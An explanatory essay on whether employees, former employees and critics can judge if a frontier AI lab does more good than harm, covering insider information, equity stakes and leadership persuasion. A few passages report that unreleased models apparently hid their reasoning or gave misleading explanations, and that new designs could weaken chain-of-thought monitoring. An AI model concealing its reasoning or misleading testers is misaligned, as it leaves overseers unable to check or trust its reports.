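# Insider knowledge and insider bias in judging whether a frontier AI lab does more good than harm

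## What is being judged when an insider says a lab does good or harm?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. People inside and outside these companies disagree about whether a given lab leaves the world better or worse off. Much of the argument rests on testimony from employees who vouch for their lab and some former employees who warn against it, and the public has little means of checking either. The value of this testimony depends first on exactly what the person is claiming.

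In late 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, where he had studied AI risk for almost seven years. He joined Anthropic to help design the document that sets out the intended character and values of its AI model, Claude. In an unusually full account of the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) judged the company "net positive in expectation for the world", meaning that he expected it to do more good than harm on average across the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. He was less sure of this than he would like to be. In the same post he wrote that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing, or playing an important part in, the extinction or full-scale disempowerment of humanity.

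The two claims can both be true, although one reader commented that the post amounted to a full justification for not taking the job. Net impact is the difference a lab's existence makes to the world, benefits minus harms, compared with a world without the lab. Suppose, using invented figures, that humanity faces a 20 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe if Anthropic does not exist and a 19 per cent chance if it does, and that Anthropic's own system causes a quarter of the catastrophes in the second case. The company then has nearly a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity, but it still lowers the total risk by one percentage point. Carlsmith's argument has this structure, though he offers no such breakdown and puts the danger from the technology as a whole in double digits.

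He thinks frontier companies can do some good things that others cannot do as well, or at all, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. His examples include alignment research (research on making AI systems act as intended) on the newest models, public demonstrations of alarming model behaviour, and advocacy for the right regulations and pauses. He thinks this good currently outweighs what Anthropic adds to the race between companies, the pace of progress and risky deployment. But he is wary of any story in which Anthropic does these things at a crippling cost to its business. This is a large reservation because some of the most valuable items on his list, such as backing a pause, could also be among the most expensive.

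An insider is a current or former employee, executive or board member of the lab being judged. An outsider is anyone judging the lab who has never worked for it or governed it, even if the lab has given them access. Carlsmith was still an outsider when he wrote on 3 November, since he was due to start in the middle of the month. But he already had a stake, which is something a person gains or loses depending on what people believe about the lab. Stakes include salary, status, friendships, reputation and equity, meaning shares or options whose value rises and falls with the company's commercial success. Carlsmith took the job while acknowledging "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives" from equity and salary.

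### The parts of net impact

Calling a lab "net positive" involves several judgements. They require different evidence, and an insider who is well placed to make one may know no more than an outsider about another.

1. Internal safety practice: what the lab tests before it releases a model, how it protects the model from theft, and whether staff follow the lab's own safety rules.
2. The honesty and judgement of leaders: whether they mean what they say, and whether they would give up revenue or a lead over rivals if safety required it.
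3. Effects on the race between labs and on the speed of AI progress.
4. Influence on law and policy, including the norms that other companies come to accept.
5. How hard it is to make advanced AI safe.

The difficulty of making AI safe belongs on the list because it can change whether the other items count as good or harm, even though it isn't a fact about any particular lab. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient, a safety failure is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and the company's alignment work mostly brings benefits sooner. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility but a large scientific effort can prevent it, so the company's main contribution is to find safe ways of training powerful systems and spread them. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly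 more capable than people, so Anthropic's job is to produce evidence of this and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions can prevent the development of dangerous AI.

A second document, *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, helps to show that the scenarios matter for the race. It was written by someone who was deciding whether to join the company's operations team and who spoke to people inside and outside it before Anthropic had published its *Core views*. The post lists the premises on which the strategy makes sense. One is that, in expectation, the lab brings forward a way of aligning AI with human-level general abilities by more months than it brings forward the AI itself. If the lab speeds up capabilities by six months and safety by nine, the world gains three months of margin, but if it speeds up safety by only three, the world loses three months.

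The result of that sum depends on which of Anthropic's scenarios is true. In the pessimistic one, there is no method to bring forward, so *b* is zero however gifted the researchers are, and every month of *a* is a loss unless the alarm works. In the optimistic one, most of the methods already exist, and a faster pace mainly means earlier benefits. So an employee can truthfully report that the safety team does superb work without settling whether the lab's net impact is positive or negative.

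People at the lab can't simply check which scenario is real either. Anthropic itself warned that the most pessimistic worlds may look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for colleagues at Anthropic, an employee judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned, though the title suggests this may not hold for later ones. Carlsmith had the impression that he worried substantially more about misalignment than the median person at the company he was joining.

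The other parts also affect one another. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Carlsmith went to Anthropic to work on, states that commercial success lets the company do research on frontier models and gives it more influence on policy and industry norms. If so, Anthropic gains its influence on law (part 4) partly by competing harder (part 3), and a witness who counts the influence should also count the competition. Internal practice can also spread. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic argued that a lab can make safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to adopt them. On that account, much of the value of good practice at one lab comes from its effects at other labs, where its own staff do not work.

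The leaders' character bears on nearly everything, because many of the hoped-for benefits depend on what they will do under commercial pressure, such as whether they will pause at the right moment, support an unwelcome law or publish frightening results. Carlsmith thought Anthropic might one day be right to drop out of the race unilaterally, and wished he were more confident that it would.

### The missing comparison

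A lab's net impact is the value of the world with the lab minus the value of the world without it. We can observe only the world with the lab. We have to imagine the other, and most of the disagreement about net impact can come from unstated differences in how people imagine it.

Askell and colleagues call Anthropic's existence "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave that ground to developers who care less about safety. The argument assumes that the lab does not affect the arrival of powerful AI, but whether the lab brings it closer is a question taken up in part 3. A critic who thinks Anthropic sped up that arrival could accept every fact about its safety practice and still reject the bet.

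Carlsmith imagined the current AI landscape with and without Anthropic, and felt worse about the version without it. He noted two weaknesses in this exercise. It requires imagining what all of Anthropic's current staff would be doing instead, which is hard to do for even one of them. Anthropic may also already absorb too much of the talent concerned with AI safety, in which case a world without it might have stronger non-profits, government bodies and safety teams at other companies.

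Whether Anthropic's founding did good or harm depends heavily on what one assumes rivals and investors would have done if the founders had stayed at OpenAI. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* reports that staff described the founding team as people who had led safety and policy work at OpenAI. A commenter objected that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also led OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, two milestones in AI capability. If the founders had stayed, OpenAI might have become more careful, or it might have moved faster. The same post records an argument that OpenAI already intended to go as fast as it could, so a new competitor gave it no further reason to hurry and might even draw away its investors and customers. The opposing worry is that another well-funded lab raises excitement about AI generally and pulls more money into the whole field.

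Carlsmith relies heavily on such a claim. He thinks the ordinary medical and economic benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, and that the only viable justification is that someone else will build it anyway. He doubts that other companies would all follow if one held back, since some competitors profess views that suggest they would continue regardless. According to Wiblin's summary, Karnofsky also rejects the idea that everyone in the race wants to slow down but feels forced to keep going. If they are right, one lab's departure would slow the field less than the lab's critics hope. Both men work at Anthropic, but working there gives them no obvious advantage in judging what other companies would do.

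People can still estimate what rivals would have done without a lab by comparing how they behaved before and after it entered the field, much as economists estimate the effect of a new competitor on prices. An employee with access to every file at Anthropic could find out what the company did and what its leaders said in private, but not what would have happened if it had never existed. The employee would have to estimate that, as would the chief executive or an outside critic.

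When an insider calls a lab net positive, part of the verdict may rest on beliefs that they held before joining and that nothing they saw inside has tested. The comments on *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* include a reply from its author that people who choose to work at Anthropic will tend to agree with the premises behind its strategy.

### The lab's impact and an employee's

Whether a lab does more good than harm is a different question from whether working there does, and insiders who defend their choice of job are often answering the second question. Carlsmith said the first was not "a decisive crux" for him, provided that his own work would do good.

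He reasoned that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful institution should expect to do harm. But one person's work can have a different effect from the institution's, sometimes large enough to outweigh their general contribution to it. He knew people concerned with AI safety who worked at institutions he considered much more likely than Anthropic to be net negative, and he still thought they were right to be there. He granted that a good result does not settle whether such a job is morally permissible, and on that question he offered an intuition about people he knew, not a proof. The judgment also depends on what the person would otherwise do, and much of his own doubt about the move concerned whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere.

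How much the answers to the two questions can differ depends on the job. In 2023, the career advice group 80,000 Hours advised readers not to take jobs making the training of very large models more efficient unless they felt very good about the lab as a force for good. It guessed that marketing and fundraising roles were also somewhat likely to be harmful. That seems right. A fundraiser's effect on the world is very nearly a smaller version of the lab's, whereas someone who protects models from theft may reduce risk even at a lab that ought not to exist. Koehler (2023), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, judged that the vast majority of roles at these companies probably speed up AI progress, including roles outside research and engineering.

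Even doing safety work does not fully separate a person's impact from their employer's. Commenters on *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* pointed out that a job with "alignment" in its title may still advance capabilities, and that good alignment research can give a harmful company the reputation it needs to recruit and raise money. 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered especially well informed whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to roles that also advance capabilities. Eleven answered, and their views varied widely.

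A thoughtful person's decision to work at a lab is weak evidence that the lab does good, since that person may think the lab harmful and their own job worthwhile. It is still some evidence. Carlsmith said he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have felt joining some of its competitors, because he thought better of its attitude to safety. Resignations are also ambiguous. Carlsmith expected that if he ever left, it would most likely be for better work elsewhere, not because of the company's ethics. A listener needs to ask which question an insider is answering, and then which of the five parts the answer draws on.

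It is hard to know whom to ask, because the people with the best access to a lab generally have the largest stakes in what others believe about it, and few people without a stake have seen inside. 80,000 Hours found it hard to tell from the outside which labs were managing to balance success against caution. Carlsmith had heard that Anthropic suffered from groupthink and from overconfidence about how far it would put safety ahead of commercial incentives. He also found this hard to assess from outside, and planned to make up his mind once he saw the culture up close. But he could do that only by taking the job, which came with a salary, colleagues and the prospect of equity.

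## What do employees know about their lab that outsiders do not?

Employees of a frontier lab learn things from its models, its documents and their colleagues that outsiders hear about late or never. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (May 2026), Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, and his editor Anders put this advantage at about two and a half months of foresight. The figure is Shlegeris's guess for someone as well connected as he is.

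### An estimate of 2.5 months

Shlegeris compared taking a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, where he would get the private information that an employee normally gets, with having a crystal ball that showed him now everything he would otherwise know some months later, including rumours. He said he would find the two equally attractive if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead and all he wanted was to learn things that help AI go well.

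Outsiders may still know less than employees after ten or eleven weeks, because the ball shows only what Shlegeris will eventually learn as an outsider. It would never show a secret that a lab keeps for good. But it shows news from every lab, while the job mostly gives him the secrets of one. The figure reflects how useful each is for AI safety in general, so someone who only wanted to judge one particular lab might reasonably set *n* higher.

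He reached the figure by considering three areas of knowledge. He thinks the most important is safety work and corporate attitudes. Employees know much more than he does about how their lab trains current models to behave as intended, what goes wrong, how staff fix it and how they prevent misuse. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, and which he thinks frontier companies have said very little about in practice. One commenter on the post thought character training was already fairly open, since OpenAI and Anthropic both write about the characters they aim for. But a company can publish that description without revealing how it trains the character into a model, or how that training interacts with the training that raises capabilities.

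Second, employees know what new models can do before outsiders do. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, about seven months before releasing it. It kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. Shlegeris's figure of 2.5 months is much lower because he thinks such long delays have become rarer. Competition now pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them. Even when Anthropic held back its Mythos model in 2026, it published test results a month after its staff began using the model. Insiders also miss things. ChatGPT's success surprised the people who built it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was better than most employees of American labs seem to have expected.

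Shlegeris considers algorithms and architecture, the technical design of the models, the least important area. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, are not far behind closed ones even though their developers have less computing power and worse data, so he infers that the leading labs have few large secrets. He also thinks most of what researchers know about misalignment doesn't depend on such details. He lists exceptions, such as the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these laws before Google DeepMind published them, and an outsider who also knew them could have predicted AI progress better.

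The inference from open-weight models is weaker than it looks. Shlegeris grants that their developers probably relied heavily on distillation, or training on the output of stronger models. A company can copy a rival's results this way without learning its methods. One commenter on the post had the impression that labs had kept many trade secrets from public research, and couldn't reconcile this with the small gap in performance.

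Shlegeris says he is "not very sure" of his bottom line. The median view of the lab staff he asked was similar, but he doesn't report how many he asked or how he chose them, and people who talk to an outside safety researcher may not be typical of their company. He also hears more than most people do. Safety researchers tell him things their employers wouldn't mind his knowing, and others occasionally let slip what sound like important commercial secrets. So the gap for a journalist, a legislator or an ordinary reader must be larger than 2.5 months, perhaps much larger.

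He also left out what people learn by doing. A commenter pointed out that reading a lab's internal results teaches less than running your own experiments there or questioning the people who ran them. Another thought employment could make some things harder to understand, because staff who are sure their company has the secret to some capability may ignore outside research on it.

Shlegeris would like someone to run a proper survey of what inside access is worth, but none seems to have appeared. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes a survey with a similar kind of question, in which the company's researchers said what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. A lab could just as easily ask its staff which confidential facts had changed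 their minds about its safety, and in which direction.

### Why the gap may shrink and then widen

Shlegeris expected the employees' lead to shrink in the short term, since a company in a close race can't hold back its best model. He expected the lead to grow if one company pulled clearly ahead, for instance because its AI systems had begun to speed up its own research. That company would be under less pressure to release anything, and the models its staff used could become much stronger than the ones it sold. A two-month delay would also leave outsiders further behind, because more would happen in that time. Companies also increasingly sell finished applications, which reveal less about the model underneath. Laws could reduce the employees' lead. Shlegeris mentions California's SB 53, which requires companies to report to a state office every three months on the risks from models they use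 internally.

There are some signs that the gap has begun to widen. In November 2026 the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, described staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who were worried about unreleased systems more powerful than anything on sale. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources said that some of these models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations. Outsiders cannot check this. But the account does not show how far ahead the internal models were, and companies have always had unreleased models better than their public ones.

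The informal contacts that Shlegeris's estimate depends on have also become riskier for employees. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers it suspected of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's reporting, gives both sides. OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and were not fired for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies passing any to reporters. One of the three said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. If that fear is widespread, a researcher in Shlegeris's position will hear less than he did in May.

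The dispute also bears on Shlegeris's low ranking of algorithms and architecture. The fired researchers said they had warned inside OpenAI about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. Current reasoning models write out much of their thinking in a chain of thought, which people can read for signs of trouble. A design that did more of the reasoning internally would weaken this check. Shlegeris had limited his claim to architectures like today's, so he wasn't necessarily wrong. But whether a lab plans to abandon readable reasoning is clearly relevant to safety, and labs guard that sort of fact most closely.

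### Where an employee has an edge

Of the five parts of net impact, employees know most about internal safety practice. They can see whether a test took place, what it found and whether anyone acted on the result. The information that outside assessors have to request suggests how much the public is missing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models with the raw chains of thought, along with non-public information on how their staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, mentions evidence from the company's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR also put more than two dozen questions to Anthropic about the report, which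 a member of the public with the same doubts could not have done.

A few outsiders now see nearly as much as employees do. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see model architecture, customer data or legally privileged material. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. An ordinary Anthropic employee may therefore know little more about safety practice than those six people, and may know less than they do about the work of other teams.

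Employees know somewhat more than outsiders about their leaders' honesty and judgement. Shlegeris wants to know how people at a lab react to evidence of misalignment and whether they would decide well under pressure. He finds this hard to assess from outside, although he notes that it isn't exactly secret. Staff hear how executives answer objections and can compare what executives promise with what they fund. But the decisions that matter most for net impact, such as whether to give up a very profitable model, are rare, and an employee may never have seen the leaders face one. Leaders can also influence what their staff believe about them. Staff also disagree with one another. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, which draws on the same Axios report, mentions several workers who doubted how seriously management took safety.

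It is also hard for employees to share this kind of knowledge in a form that outsiders can check. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, announced that it can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). This may be a sensible guard against gossip. But much of what employees know about their leaders comes from conversation, so the public will mostly have to get it from employees who speak for themselves and who have stakes in the lab.

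Employees know only a little more than outsiders about the race between labs. They know their own company's plans, sometimes years before a line of research works, and this helps them judge how much the company adds to the pace. Its effect on rivals depends on what the rivals know and intend. Some labs track rumours about their competitors well, but Shlegeris notes that employees otherwise have to wait for news of other companies like everyone else. He had heard that OpenAI, while keeping quiet about the training method behind its reasoning models, wrongly assumed that other companies already knew of it. If so, people with full access to one lab's secrets misjudged the size of their lead, which is close to the central fact in any argument about racing.

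Insiders still disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe, despite their access to private evidence. Some employees told Shlegeris that what they had learned about training and alignment problems had moderately changed their views of the risk, while others said the private information made no great difference. The Axios report described researchers and executives as divided over whether to continue developing the most advanced models at all. Some of that division may come from different stakes or different access, but so much disagreement among people who had seen the private evidence would be surprising if it were decisive. This could change. If unreleased models really do deceive their testers, staff have early evidence on the hardest part of the problem, and outsiders will get it only when the lab or its employees choose to share it.

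Employees vary in how much they know about their lab's influence on law and policy. Those who meet legislators know what they asked for, but a researcher who trains models may know no more about that influence than a careful newspaper reader.

### What employees cannot see inside their own company

Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee closes "more than half" of the information gap between a researcher like himself and the company's chief executive. That could still leave a good deal the employee doesn't know, some of it deliberately withheld. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying*, which relays a Financial Times report, describes "information tenting", which restricts employees to projects they are cleared for. During the development of o1, only cleared colleagues could discuss the project with the people working on it. So one of Shlegeris's best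 examples of inside knowledge was kept from some of OpenAI's own staff, and an employee could have vouched for the company in good faith that year without knowing about its most important model.

Information can fail to spread even when nobody is hiding it. In an online discussion of what a handful of safety-minded employees could achieve at a careless lab, one participant argued that information normally flows poorly in any fast-moving organisation with more than a thousand people. The participant based this on experience at Google and admitted that it might not apply to other companies, but was willing to bet that most Anthropic and OpenAI employees with a view would agree.

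An employee's testimony about work outside their own field may rest on gossip. In 2024 Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who had spent six months at Anthropic and left in mid-2022, posted some mostly favourable remarks about the company. A reader asked how much he had known about its policy work, both as an employee and since. Nanda replied that he had heard various bits of gossip at both times and wasn't confident that he understood any of it. He said policy was not his field, though he offered a guess about how Anthropic would compare with other labs. He also thought it entirely plausible that the company's net impact was negative.

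Two critics took this as a sign of a wider problem. One worried that technical people who felt uneasy about Anthropic's policy positions would tell themselves that policy is complicated and defer to Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark. This critic argued that many of the company's researchers would not notice if it were dishonest or working to weaken regulation. The other had heard from a surprising number of people at respected policy organisations that Anthropic's policy work was mostly unhelpful, yet its employees relied on their policy team and did not change their minds.

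The evidence on both sides of this exchange was thin. Nanda had left two years earlier, and one researcher's modesty about policy can't show what the rest of the staff believed. The critic who cited outside specialists didn't name them or say what they had seen, and specialists who wanted stricter laws might call a company unhelpful just because it disagreed with them. The argument about accountability holds despite these doubts. Some people had trusted Anthropic partly because they expected its safety researchers to resign or speak out if it did something seriously wrong. That expectation is reasonable for bad conduct the researchers can see. But if the researchers rely on the policy team's account of its own work, the fact that none has resigned over policy is only weak evidence that the policy work is good.

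In October 2026 a leak gave outsiders an unusual look at this work. Politico reported that Anthropic's representatives had quietly pitched a draft federal AI safety bill to lawmakers. The bill would let a federal judge halt a dangerous model at the Commerce Department's request and would override certain state laws, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the draft put ideas the company had already published into legislative language, and that it had gone to a small number of congressional offices working on these issues. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces his statement.

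It is unclear how many employees knew of the draft before the leak. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies is a real job now*, Robert Wiblin wrote that the private approach had made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to object. Mowshowitz evidently expected some Anthropic employees to learn of the company's lobbying from his blog, and he hurried out a first post, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, partly so that employees could look into the matter and ask questions.

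Once the text of the draft bill was public, working at Anthropic gave a researcher little advantage in judging whether it would make the world safer. Lawyers and policy specialists had the useful skills, but most of them work elsewhere, and they disagreed too. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker in important ways than a rival bill before the House of Representatives. Another commentator, Ketan Ramakrishnan, called it "astonishingly bad".

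## What could bias employees, former employees and outside critics?

### What employees stand to gain or lose

Employees see more of their lab than outsiders do, and many of them also own part of it. In November 2026 Anthropic went public at $83 a share. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

Much of the staff's stake consists of options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. On 30 September, holders of Anthropic's options could buy shares at an average of $2.91 each and had a paper gain of $119 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. About $73 billion of that gain was on options they had already earned through their service and could use immediately. The other $46 billion generally depends on their staying at the company.

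The company had about 5,300 employees at the time, so the total averages more than $22 million each. That average is misleading because some holders have left and the earliest recruits paid far less for their shares. Options from 2023 or before cost 52 cents on average. More than four-fifths of the staff have joined since the end of 2024, and a junior employee from the early years may own more than a senior one who arrived just before the offering. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that roughly 2,800 current and former employees hold at least $1 million in equity they have already earned, before tax. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that 598 employees other than the founders hold at least $100 million. Both estimates come from models, and Reuters could not verify them.

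Most of this wealth will depend on the share price for some time. Employees could sell 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day and may sell another 35 per cent after the company's annual results in early 2027. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, many can neither sell nor give away the bulk of their shares until the spring. After that, most must commit in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date, and many must then wait 60 days. These rules make it harder to profit from secret information, but they also mean that an employee who discloses a serious safety problem will probably still own most of their shares when the price falls.

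Many employees intend to give much of the money away, and Anthropic adds to their gifts. For relatively early staff, the company gives three shares for every one the employee donates, on up to half of their equity. *akrolsmir's shortform* reports that the company's careers page offers newer staff a one-for-one match on up to a quarter. Suppose an early employee holds $1 million in shares and pledges half. Charities would receive $500,000 from the employee and $1.5 million from Anthropic, and the employee would keep $500,000. If the share price then halved, the employee would lose $250,000 and the charities would lose $1 million.

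A pledge changes who benefits from a high share price, but it doesn't make the donor indifferent to the price. Someone who cares more about their chosen causes than about their own wealth may want a high price even more because of the matching. Employees may have pledged about $23 billion, and the company's contribution could reach about $53 billion, according to TechCrunch estimates reported in UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The seven founders have separately promised 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, though Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that they could withdraw the pledge.

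OpenAI's shares are not yet on the market, so anyone with equity in the company has a reason to hope for good news about it until the offering. The company filed confidential papers for an offering in June 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026), and then delayed it. The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026) reports that in November its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would be ready in 2027. Because the filing is confidential, it does not show the public what staff own.

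Anthropic's leaders seem to regard the money as a risk too. According to Axios' *Scoop* (August 2026), every job candidate has a culture interview. One recalled the interviewer asking how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety measures that could reduce revenue, perhaps because interviewers don't follow a fixed script. Two former employees said the question was not part of the process in their time, and posts on Blind, an anonymous website for workers, suggest interviewers were asking it in 2025. One source said Dario Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

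The question is probably a weak filter. Candidates can guess the answer the company wants, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching. One person wrote on Blind that they had honestly said they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like it. The interview may therefore favour people who hide their interest in money as well as people who care little about it. Even a sincere candidate is only predicting how they would feel about losing shares they don't yet own.

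### Does equity change anyone's judgement?

Carlsmith's announcement that he was joining Anthropic led to a frank argument about equity in the comments. Adam Scholl asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking it. Scholl thought that anyone evaluating Claude's character should first make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums if they concluded that further training or deployment was unsafe. He thought people with influence over risk assessments should ideally sell their shares in other AI companies too, but he considered a stake in their own employer much worse because staff have more power over its value.

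An Anthropic employee replied that their own equity hardly affected their decisions. They had made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. They did not notice their wealth influencing them when they argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and they thought someone motivated by equity would put more effort into reducing their tax. Social and professional surroundings seemed to them to distort judgment far more. They guessed that choosing, for example, between living in Berkeley and San Francisco had easily ten times as much effect as equity on how someone approaches these questions.

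The employee also argued that giving up their shares would barely change their incentives. Colleagues with far larger holdings want to fund much the same causes, so even with no equity the employee would have 99 per cent as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed commercially. This may well be true, and it weakens the case for Scholl's remedy. But it also implies that everyone who cares about those causes, including people who have never worked at the company, has the same reason to hope for a high share price. That would be a bias shared by many witnesses, so a listener could not remove it by consulting more of them.

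Another commenter objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence that money has no effect. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to be sceptical and listed pressures that they did feel, including a stable, high-status job, a reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the attraction of having inside knowledge. They still felt quite sure that equity was only a tiny part of the pressure on them. The commenter had the stronger argument. Someone could test the employee's claim by comparing how often employees with large and small holdings support safety measures that cost the company money, but nobody in the discussion had such figures. Researchers have measured insider bias in some other industries.

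The remark about tax at least concerns behaviour. But someone else in the thread, who had spent a lot of time that year on tax and donation planning and helping colleagues with theirs, believed that many employees who had been able to sell shares earlier had used the proceeds to exercise more options, because this could greatly increase how much they could later donate if the price rose. If so, some of the most charitable employees deliberately increased their financial stake in Anthropic.

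One participant doubted that anyone with equity would face an obvious choice between money and human survival. People can measure so little about AI risk that the evidence will usually be ambiguous, and even honourable people tend to rationalise when it is. On this view, the danger is that equity will bias many small judgements, such as whether a worrying test result needs another week of work. Another participant suggested that someone who could be swayed by equity was perhaps the wrong person for the job, but this assumes that the choice would be obvious.

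Some commenters cared more about Carlsmith refusing equity than about the employee doing so, because the public might one day need to rely on Carlsmith's word. Others pointed out that a shareholder's warning can be more convincing because it is a statement against interest, a claim that harms the speaker if people believe it. Which effect matters more may depend on the audience. Colleagues understand what is good for the company, so they may listen to someone who admits that a safety decision will hurt everyone's shares, including the speaker's. Outsiders often can't tell what is good for the company, and many already suspect that labs talk about extinction to help sell the product.

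Carlsmith agreed that equity created a real conflict of interest. It could distort his beliefs about safety, or leave them accurate but give him a reason to put shareholders' interests ahead of the world's. He thought this was especially true of leaders, who have the most equity and influence. Refusing shares would help a good deal, though an employee may still keep quiet to protect a salary.

But he was unwilling to turn down so much money lightly. He could donate some of it. He also wanted security, the freedom to choose or pay for his own later projects, and the means to help his family and perhaps raise children. He acknowledged that these reasons were partly selfish and that he gave them weight.

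Carlsmith was also unsure which general rule would be best. A lab could remove this conflict entirely by paying everyone in cash. It could also pay only safety staff in cash and match their colleagues' total pay. But if safety staff gave up their equity without compensation, their jobs would pay far less than jobs advancing capabilities, and some strong researchers who care about both safety and money would choose capabilities work. For the time being, he planned to accept his shares if he stayed long enough to receive them, and to give them up later if his role or his thinking changed.

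That plan leaves the decision to Carlsmith at a time when the equity, and a year or more at the company, may already have affected his judgement. He could have strengthened the plan by stating in advance which new responsibilities or events would lead him to sell.

A stake can also change what people say without changing what they believe. Carlsmith agreed to get Anthropic's approval for public writing about his work there. He could otherwise write freely, provided he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He still expected informal social pressure, and he knew the public would read his views differently once he worked for an AI company, which might discourage him from raising a subject. So when an employee says nothing about a problem, outsiders can't safely infer that the employee sees none.

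### How leaders can mislead without lying

Employees get much of their understanding of their lab from the people who run it. In a comment on a post criticising Anthropic, Lucie Philippon asked how this might affect their judgement. She listed incidents that looked bad from outside: Anthropic had advanced the frontier when some people expected it not to, it had accepted investment from Gulf states, and the post accused it of misrepresenting RAISE, an AI safety bill in New York. She supposed that leaders had explained each one internally and that staff had found the explanations convincing.

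Philippon proposed two hypotheses consistent with what outsiders could see. Either the leaders were still pursuing Anthropic's mission and had given staff their true reasons, or they were no longer reliably pursuing it and were using their persuasiveness and private information to convince staff that they still were. She urged employees to keep both possibilities in mind and to plan what they would do if the second were true. They would then have to decide whether to stay at Anthropic in the same way they would decide whether to stay at OpenAI or any other AI company.

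An Anthropic employee found coordinated deception extremely implausible, partly because the company is full of people who had left OpenAI in protest at that sort of conduct, which would make a conspiracy hard to maintain. The employee thought it much more likely that the leaders meant well but sometimes damaged the mission anyway. The leaders might hold biased beliefs about what the mission required, or report events selectively in their own interest without feeling dishonest. Some harm might also come from incompetence, from staff who cared less about the mission, or from decisions nobody had thought through. The writer of the critical post, who had disowned Philippon's summary of his argument, said this list was closer to his own view.

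The employee is probably right about deception, but a sincere mistake would be nearly as worrying. An executive who wants to accept an investment will look for good reasons to accept it and may sincerely believe the ones they find. They then present those reasons to staff, with confidential facts that make them more persuasive. Because staff cannot repeat the argument, the outsiders best placed to object never hear it. Nobody inside detects a lie, because the executive is sincere. The people who left OpenAI would probably notice a plot, but they might miss a mistake that follows from beliefs they share with the founders.

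A thoughtful executive would have a convincing explanation for either a sound decision or a self-serving one, so the explanation does little to help an employee tell them apart. An employee could learn more from whether the leaders gave their reasons before the decision or only after complaints, and from whether they have ever reversed a profitable decision because staff rejected their reasons.

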